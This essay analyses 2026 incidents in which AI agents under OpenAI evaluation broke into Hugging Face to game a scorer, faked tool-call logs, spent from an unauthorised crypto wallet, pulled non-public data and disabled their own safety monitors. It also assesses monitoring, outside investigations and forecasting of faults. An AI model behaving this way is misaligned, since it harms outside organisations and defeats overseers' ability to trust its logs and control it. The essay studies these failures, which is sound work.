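Some of this behaviour came from training. The agents that rebuilt the message board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used a talk by OpenAI to date the start of training for a "highly persistent" experimental model to 11 June, when the board was already a month old. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its infrastructure both became more common over a training run that contributed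 to the model behind the attack. In some cases the model had received a positive reward for such probing.

The evaluation made the problem worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents that already had the answer they needed kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

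Expecting responders to discover all this over a weekend would be unfair, but they could have kept the evaluation off until someone had explained what the agents were doing. Instead, OpenAI restarted it the day after the rebuild, and the behaviour returned within a day.

### Who noticed the break-in

The first confirmed exposure of confidential data from Hugging Face came on 11 July, and the intrusion lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether its own data had been affected.

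OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity on its own network, and nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. As Willison recounts, OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because the attacker had used them. OpenAI thus discovered that the attacker was its own swarm of agents.

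Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack at least three days before OpenAI did, without any access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI was also lucky that the agents turned back to its internal network after 13 July, because that activity triggered the alert. If they had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection, or waited for Hugging Face to make it.

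OpenAI responded quickly to the alert. It began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, and in the first hours of 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It told Hugging Face the same day and published a first notice on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Shutting down the model took longer. OpenAI reported all workloads from the model's family shut down by 23 July, stopped training and running the model itself on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. Mitigation took between six hours and ten days, depending on which step counts as the end.

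### How long detection took

The table counts the delay from each plausible starting point:

| Starting point | Date | Days to OpenAI's alert (19 July) | Days to the link with Hugging Face (20 July) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First unauthorised message | 12 May | 68 | 69 |
| First unintended internet access | 26 May | 54 | 55 |
| Alert traced to ExploitGym | 27 June | 22 | 23 |
| Security incident opened | 5 July | 14 | 15 |
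| Internet access regained | 8 July | 11 | 12 |
| First intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | 8 | 9 |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | 16 July | 3 | 4 |

The fairest starting point is probably 26 May, when agents first did something that OpenAI had specifically tried to prevent and that could affect outsiders. Starting on 12 May would be harsh, because the first note was a request for a missing file and harmed nobody, while 11 July would be generous, because the attack grew out of behaviour that OpenAI had already seen.

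Even counting from that date, OpenAI's speed depends on what counts as detection. If the team's observation in late May counts, OpenAI detected the failure almost at once but took 40 days to attempt a repair and 54 to begin shutting the evaluation down. If detection requires somebody with authority to understand that the behaviour was dangerous, it took 54 days, and mitigation began within six hours. A company could truthfully publish only the second account and appear to have responded very quickly. On either account, OpenAI did not fix the failure within days of its start.

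### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system examines a model's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI says the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

There are good reasons to take this seriously. The agents often wrote plainly about what they were doing, and one noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Before the attack, OpenAI also already used monitors of this kind on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations involved in this incident. Extending those monitors to more places is much easier than inventing new ones.

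But OpenAI knew by August what it was looking for. When it went back over old training and evaluation records, it used the findings of its investigation to adjust the monitor so that it would flag a larger share of the kinds of bad behaviour seen in this incident. A monitor adjusted this way ought to catch that incident. OpenAI did not say whether the version in its more-than-a-day claim included those improvements, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from hindsight.

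OpenAI also gave no false-alarm rate with the claim. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms over a million harmless runs, and staff might start to dismiss real ones. A better test would run a monitor, unchanged since a given date, on incidents its designers had not yet studied.

An earlier alert helps only if people act on it. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May and again on 27 June, and the activity continued both times. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the staff on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

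This rule would have made a difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, so the rule would have called for a pause by 12:33, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of one of the company's host machines.

If the rule had applied on 27 June, it might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The responders had established that the activity was real, so they could hardly have called it a false alarm. But the rule covers only alerts that someone has classed as severe, and staff who thought the test was behaving normally might not have classed this one that way. The rule also would not have prevented the restart on 7 July, because it is only about pausing. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can approve restarts. Whether they help will depend on whether the person approving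 a restart has to understand the failure first.

### Other break-ins came to light later

OpenAI took far longer to find several less famous cases. In June, for example, its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, one to three months later, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, on 10 September.

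OpenAI disclosed four more June cases in mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, on 26 June, a model needed something and paid for it with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, at least 67 days later.

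OpenAI classed two of the four as critical. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that in the other, a model looking for public information changed an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables and did not tell its evaluators. The fourth model reached the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to keep isolated.

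The hospital case helps explain why such behaviour can go unnoticed. Another AI model graded the responses, marking some correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. If a grader rewards correct answers however the agent got them, the developer may be training the agent to break in again.

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Claude models had also broken into three real organisations, during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, three to four months after the earliest case. Without knowing when Anthropic recognised that first breach, we can't tell how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow disclosure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the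 Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened, but it gives no dates, so we can't separate the two for Meta either.

### Slow to find or slow to tell

A company may announce an incident late because it did not know about it, or because it knew and kept quiet. Better monitoring would help only in the first case.

The wiki incident was at least partly a failure to disclose. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI officials had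 known about it and chosen not to make it public. The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. According to CNA, OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it.

On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of other misbehaviour. Some concerned models that hid mistakes or wrote instructions for later versions of themselves. Such behaviour is worrying, but it is not a break-in. Two involved unauthorised uploads to the internet. In October 2025, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file to a hosting service so that it could cite the file. In April 2026, an agent put files online to share with other agents working on the same task.

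The October case shows how hard it can be to work out when a company detected a failure. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behaviour the company had observed in the last six months. If that is literally true, OpenAI did not notice the October upload until March at the earliest. But the wording may be loose, in which case the company could have known for most of the eleven months before it told anyone.

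| Case | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When it disclosed it | Time to detect | Time from recognition to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | To the government, 10 September | 1–3 months | 10–40 days |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June 2026 | September | Mid-October | 67–96 days | About 2–6 weeks |
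| Anthropic's three breaches | From April 2026 | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wiki posts | Spring 2026 | Unknown | 5 September, after outsiders published | Unknown | Unknown |
| Upload to create a citation | October 2025 | Unknown | 16 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Upload to share files | April 2026 | Unknown | 16 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

Like the chatbot failures, these cases cannot be used to estimate a typical delay. OpenAI said that the September reports did not cover every incident or show how often such behaviour happens. By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later.

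OpenAI set itself deadlines in September. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework would therefore have set no date for disclosing the most serious incident, though OpenAI made it public within a day of recognising it. The targets also don't cover the months before anybody notices a case.

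OpenAI appears to be getting faster at finding and disclosing incidents. When Forlini wrote about its page on 16 October, the page already included an incident from 6 October, so the company had found and published it within ten days. On 20 October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two more October cases, in which agents had disabled or weakened the systems meant to catch them. It said it could not yet satisfactorily explain why they had done so.

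## What does a fast fix depend on, and could outsiders supply it?

Outsiders could do much more of the repair work than they do now, because their main obstacle is access. Builders also know their own systems well, which saves time in an emergency. But the evidence from 2026 does not show that only people who have trained a frontier model can repair one.

### What a repairer needs

Repair starts when somebody notices a fault, and people outside the company can do that too. Users were the first to complain about most of the chatbot faults, and Hugging Face spotted the July attack before OpenAI did. But a developer receives complaints from many customers, so its staff can see a pattern that no single customer could. A regulator could also collect complaints, or require companies to forward them.

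A fast fix also depends on logs of what users asked and what the model did. The developer or the cloud company that runs the model for it has these logs. They are easy to copy for outside investigators, but they contain private conversations and commercial secrets, so the investigators would have to work under confidentiality rules.

To find a root cause in training, investigators also need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its reward signals and its training data. OpenAI could trace the goblin habit to one reward signal only because it had both the scores and the training outputs. A builder can give outside investigators this access with little added risk of theft if they work on its premises.

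Control of the servers is harder to share. Two organisations that can both change a live system may undo each other's work, so it makes sense for only the builder to make changes. A second party could still have the power to stop the system, though this would cause some unnecessary shutdowns.

Builders also hold the earlier versions of their models. Keeping a safe one ready mostly takes storage and planning, and a rule could require it.

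That leaves skill, which a company cannot simply hand over. Outsiders can hire people who have it or try to learn it themselves. The argument from repair depends on whether they can learn it without training frontier models.

### Restricting a model after release

In an emergency the first job is to limit the damage, which usually takes less understanding than repairing the model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out five kinds of restriction that a developer can combine:

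- User restrictions block particular people or groups, or keep the model available only to an approved list.
- Rate limits cap how many prompts users can send, or how many people or applications can use the model.
- Capability limits include filtering dangerous outputs, shortening the text a model can take in at once, and stopping customers from fine-tuning it.
- Use limits ban high-stakes applications or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
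- Shutdown ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting its power or destroying it, and can include a ban on relaunching until independent reviewers approve.

If someone is using a model to design a pathogen, closing the account may contain the problem at once, provided the design has not already spread. Changing the model so that it refuses such requests from everyone takes longer, and the developer then has to test that the change works and has not caused new faults.

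All five restrictions depend on the developer, or another party upstream of the users, still controlling access to the model. They are largely unenforceable for models whose weights are public, and useless against stolen copies. The other party could be a cloud company. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large AI deployments run in data centres owned by cloud companies, which could help detect harmful uses, identify who is running a model and enforce a shutdown.

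Other industries share this kind of authority. At Toyota, any worker could pull a cord to stop the production line. When a company pauses a vaccine trial because a participant has fallen ill, an independent safety board investigates and advises on whether to restart, and regulators review that advice. This can be slow, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. But a similar arrangement would have given somebody outside OpenAI a say in whether to resume its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

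Outside authority is useful partly because the developer, which is often best placed to switch a model off, may also lose the most by doing so. Pulling a model can break customers' products, which damages the developer's reputation, costs it revenue and may breach its contracts. Customers may also move to a competitor, which may be less careful. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, but few other products depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more products rely on them.

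The framework is for released models, so much of it would not have helped with the July attack. The agents were under test inside OpenAI, so there was no customer to block. Cutting off their tools or shutting them down would have worked. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted its researchers' access to it.

### How Hugging Face defended itself

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company found and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it. The company used an AI system to sort its security alerts, and several signals together suggested a break-in. It closed the two routes by which a malicious dataset could run code on its servers, removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity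 and begun its forensic work when the two companies' teams made contact.

That work meant going through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and find out which credentials the intruders had touched, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack code. Hugging Face wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own machines.

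Lack of access was the obstacle here too. Hugging Face, the victim, could not get a commercial model to read the evidence, although OpenAI had been running its own models with reduced refusals for the evaluation that led to the attack. Afterwards OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defenders, so this was access that a builder could grant.

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim because it works with AI models every day and had the hardware to run a large one. A hospital might have managed much less. Hugging Face could protect itself but not other targets, because it could not stop the agents at their source.

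Timing may also have helped. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July and that activity against Hugging Face had dropped significantly. So it is hard to say how well the company's defences would have held if all the agents had still been active.

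### What outside investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the investigation. OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data they saw came from 7 July or later. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. It could also remove confidential information from their report.

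Wijk and colleagues' most useful finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had said on 21 July that the agents broke in to obtain test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks.

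Some evidence supported the first explanation. The investigators had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's August report also covered the agents' worry about the scorer, but it drew partly on the outside investigation.

The investigators also counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. They found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent had tampered with the record of a command or its result. All the fakes they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Anyone inside or outside the company who uses logs to repair agents now has to check whether the agents have altered those logs.

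Outsiders also published details that OpenAI had left out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt given to the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not print the prompt either, but they reported that OpenAI had used it to clearly tell each agent to exploit one specific vulnerability and that any other approach would fail. Forlini also found Hugging Face's technical post-mortem noticeably more detailed than OpenAI's, which came out four weeks later.

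This is evidence of skill in diagnosis, but not in repair. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's planned fixes would work. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. A full inquiry would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check the proposed remedies, which METR acknowledges could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Whether the three investigators could have found the root cause is unknown, because they had no chance to try.

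### Repairing a model that somebody else trained

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The research was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and repaired small open-weight models that other organisations had trained.

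Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, apply it for about half an hour on one high-end chip, and then see the model's scores on three to five public tests. The researchers did not allow the agents to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and kept an additional test hidden from them.

The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

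share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven repairs a lower score. A method that closes 0.8 of the gap on two tests and 0.1 on a third gets 0.4 overall, compared with about 0.57 under an ordinary average.

On all ten faults, the agents' top method improved on the original model in the held-back test, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the improvements closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. But the repaired models scored lower at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Those drops were within the margin of error, so the researchers could rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller real loss.

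For comparison, 28 human safety researchers supplied 30 ideas on seven of the faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and a paper on one of the faults, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake that idea.

Anthropic cautions against comparing these figures directly, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably exaggerated. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while six human ideas averaged 20 per cent. But Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human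 idea.

Even with those cautions, the study suggests that repairing a model doesn't require having trained it. The agents reduced known faults in models that were new to them, using the weights, a good test and one chip. Advice from experienced people did not obviously help, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not.

The study is weaker evidence about frontier models in a crisis. The agents started with a known fault and a test for it, whereas developers in the chatbot cases often spent weeks getting to that point. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning, so the agents may have suppressed symptoms without removing the cause. In a test closer to real conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the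 gap, against 72 per cent for the released model. That test needed an unfinished model that only Anthropic could supply.

Outsiders who use such agents would also depend on whoever provides the underlying model, a dependence that caused problems for Hugging Face in July. Anthropic has released the software for running its automated researchers, and Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already released an agent for reducing similar faults. Both outsiders and developers who automate their own repairs still need somebody to judge the results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when agents do safety research, their mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

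### What experience adds in an emergency

Builders can reply that access does little for people who don't know the systems, and that an emergency is a bad time to learn them. Some failures happen very fast. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault.

The METR and Redwood investigation supports this reply. The original plan was for two days on site, but the investigators made two further visits and substantially revised their understanding on each. They relied on OpenAI's staff to explain how the company had assembled the data. They also worked after the attack was over, when a wrong guess could delay a report but could not let an intruder into another company.

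I would expect any newcomer to have had the same trouble, though, including an engineer who had trained frontier models at Anthropic.

Experience saves time when it is with the company's own systems, and training a frontier model elsewhere does not provide that. Even a company's own staff can lack it. The OpenAI staff who rebuilt Artifactory in July did not know about the message board, although some of their colleagues did.

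Outsiders can gain this familiarity before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend written response plans that specify who can make which decisions, and training for the most likely and most serious events. Outside evaluators could take part in that training, and those Amodei wants to place inside AI companies would learn the systems through daily work. It is unknown whether they would be as quick as the company's engineers. A fair test would give both groups the same fault and the same access, and measure how long each takes to fix it.

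The builders' advantage therefore comes more from knowledge at some stages of a repair than at others. Their ability to stop a model comes almost entirely from their position as its owner and operator. Working out what happened also depends mostly on position, though familiarity with the system helps somewhat. Knowledge could matter most in fixing the root cause of a failure in a frontier model, where changes to rewards and data can have unexpected effects, but outsiders have had too little access for anyone to know how well they would do. The premise that outsiders could not have made the same fixes is largely true today, but mainly because builders control access, which a government could require them to share.

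## Can builders turn past failures into predictions?

Builders can now forecast some of a new chatbot's faults before release by having it reply to old conversations. The forecasts are useful for familiar faults that appear at least a few times in every 100,000 replies. They give almost no warning of rare disasters or of damage that agents might do to other people's systems.

Foresight and repair draw on the same records. Engineers search a model's logs to find out why it misbehaved, and researchers can use those logs to estimate how often its successor will misbehave.

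### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The fullest test of this idea comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that works like this:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after software has removed identifying details.
2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
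3. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
5. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and freeze the instructions for an AI grader, which counts how often each kind occurs. Those rates are the forecast.
6. If OpenAI releases the model, the same grader counts again in real conversations.

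The last step shows how wrong the forecast was, which ordinary testing before release does not.

The method doesn't require anyone to write questions designed to bring out a particular fault. That removes part of the problem behind GPT-4o's sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for. But someone still has to describe the fault to the grader, and sycophancy was not among the study's 20 categories. The closest category covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.

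Real conversations are also useful because models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better in them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4 per cent of the real conversations and 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones as tests. It correctly labelled almost all the traditional evaluations as tests.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that ChatGPT should not produce, such as hate speech, and the other nine mostly cover deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations from business customers, Codex and the API, as well as any with an attached file, so their results describe ordinary ChatGPT use.

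### What was blind and what was hindsight

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers worked out the others in retrospect, when OpenAI already had data on how those models behaved.

Williams and colleagues first filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released it. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. They therefore made the revised forecasts without seeing the results, but too late to inform the launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered but doesn't mention the revision.

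After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing with their forecasts. One had made OpenAI's older tests look less accurate than they were. The other, a copying error, put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both made the simulation look better than it should have. The researchers corrected them and published the results for every version, which is good practice, but the corrections mean the final comparisons are no longer strictly blind.

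### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the true rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 92 per cent of comparable cases, against 54 per cent for the challenging prompts.

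Those percentages represent 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Only four of the 13 came from the blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right, and the older tests got two. Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not show a change in either direction. Across all 20 categories, including those the older tests did not cover, the simulation was right in 84 per cent of cases with a change that large.

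Before launching a model, a company does not know which rates will change by that much. When smaller changes are included, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of 27 cases, and the older tests did so in 16.

Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of model and category. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are always common and others always rare, so even a crude forecast will correlate well with the actual rates. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

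Beating that no-change assumption was the study's main preregistered goal, and the method failed to do so (p = 0.66). The researchers scored each forecast with this formula:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of faulty replies among N. A lower score is better, because it means the real count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

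The table gives six of those categories, in faults per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual (the no-change guess) | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
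| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common faults affect the average score most. The simulation would have beaten the no-change assumption if fabricated facts were left out, but it would have lost by much more if lying about tools, its best category, were left out. Because the average depends so heavily on these two categories, it cannot show which forecast is better.

The no-change assumption also can never predict a change, a defect that its score doesn't reflect. GPT-5.4's rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation had a smaller error than the no-change assumption in eight of them.

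But its warnings were not very reliable either. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast implied a fall but the rate rose. Williams and colleagues judged direction by comparing two simulations, one for each model, which can cancel some of this error. For harassment, that comparison reduces the predicted fall to almost nothing.

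OpenAI put the median error across all the forecasts at a factor of 1.5, which is small enough for a company to predict roughly how common a fault will be. Some errors were about ten times larger.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that the rate would not change would have been off by a factor of about three.

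Calculator hacking is also the study's best evidence that the method can discover a fault nobody had listed. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues say their automated audit would have found it before that model's release. But they ran this check in retrospect, so it raises the same doubt as the agent monitor that OpenAI adjusted with hindsight. The behaviour was also fairly common, which made it easy to find. The researchers call the result encouraging but limited because it rests on one case.

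An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit's assumptions hold, this rules out any new kind with a rate above roughly 3 in 100,000. One of them is that the audit never misses a fault that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

To find out why some forecasts were so far off, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This kept the model and the conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the artificial environment. That environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

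The team suspects that the main cause was generating replies with a different system from the one ChatGPT uses, and has since fixed this. A blind forecast for a later model would show whether the fix worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the model's safety report, called the method "still experimental" and warned that its biases are sometimes significant.

### Failures too rare to appear

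OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one example, but a service with hundreds of millions of conversations would produce dozens.

Other researchers have tried to estimate such risks before the failure appears. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's answer to the same question varies. If a question produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, a tester who tries it once will almost always see a safe answer. If people ask it 10,000 times, there is about a 63 per cent chance of at least one dangerous answer.

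They therefore estimate a probability of failure for each test question and look at how the highest probability grows as the number of questions increases. Their forecast assumes a power law:

−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

In this formula, p(n) is the failure probability of the most dangerous question one would expect to find among n, and the researchers fit C and k to the ten most dangerous questions in their test. In a made-up example, the worst of 100 questions fails once in 100 million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The number of attempts per failure has gone from eight zeros to four. If the zeros keep halving with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 questions will fail once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten.

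When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide for a launch decision, but such a forecast is far more informative than a test that found no failures. The method assumes that the test questions resemble those the model will get after release. The misuse forecasts also assume that attackers do not change their approach when it fails.

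*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling instead. The researchers alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer to correct for the change. For example, an answer that the altered copy gives once in ten attempts and the original would give once in a million gets a weight of 1/100,000. This lets researchers estimate a tiny probability from a manageable number of samples, but they need access to the model's internals and a question to ask it.

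*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests ways of finding transcripts that a model could plausibly produce and that contain a rare behaviour, such as profanity or a sudden change of language. Like the other two methods, this kind of search needs somebody to specify the behaviour first, so it helps more with estimating how often a known fault occurs than with finding one nobody has imagined.

### New uses and agents

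A simulation built from old conversations can also fail to predict what people will do with a new model. Users ask a more capable model for different things, and a new tool lets it fail in new ways. This mattered little for GPT-5.4, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities.

Agents are harder to simulate because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that change files or contact other systems. Giving an unreleased model real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of earlier tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change them.

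The researchers tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees. They asked a judge model to pick the real session from a pair. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had no such help and 49.5 per cent when the imitator had all of it, about the same as guessing. But a simulated session can look real without correctly predicting what will happen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked through a message board shared by hundreds of others, which a replay of one employee's coding session would be unlikely to reproduce.

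*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an internal model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. It published these findings on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It is unknown whether anyone had run the new tests on the models behind that attack.

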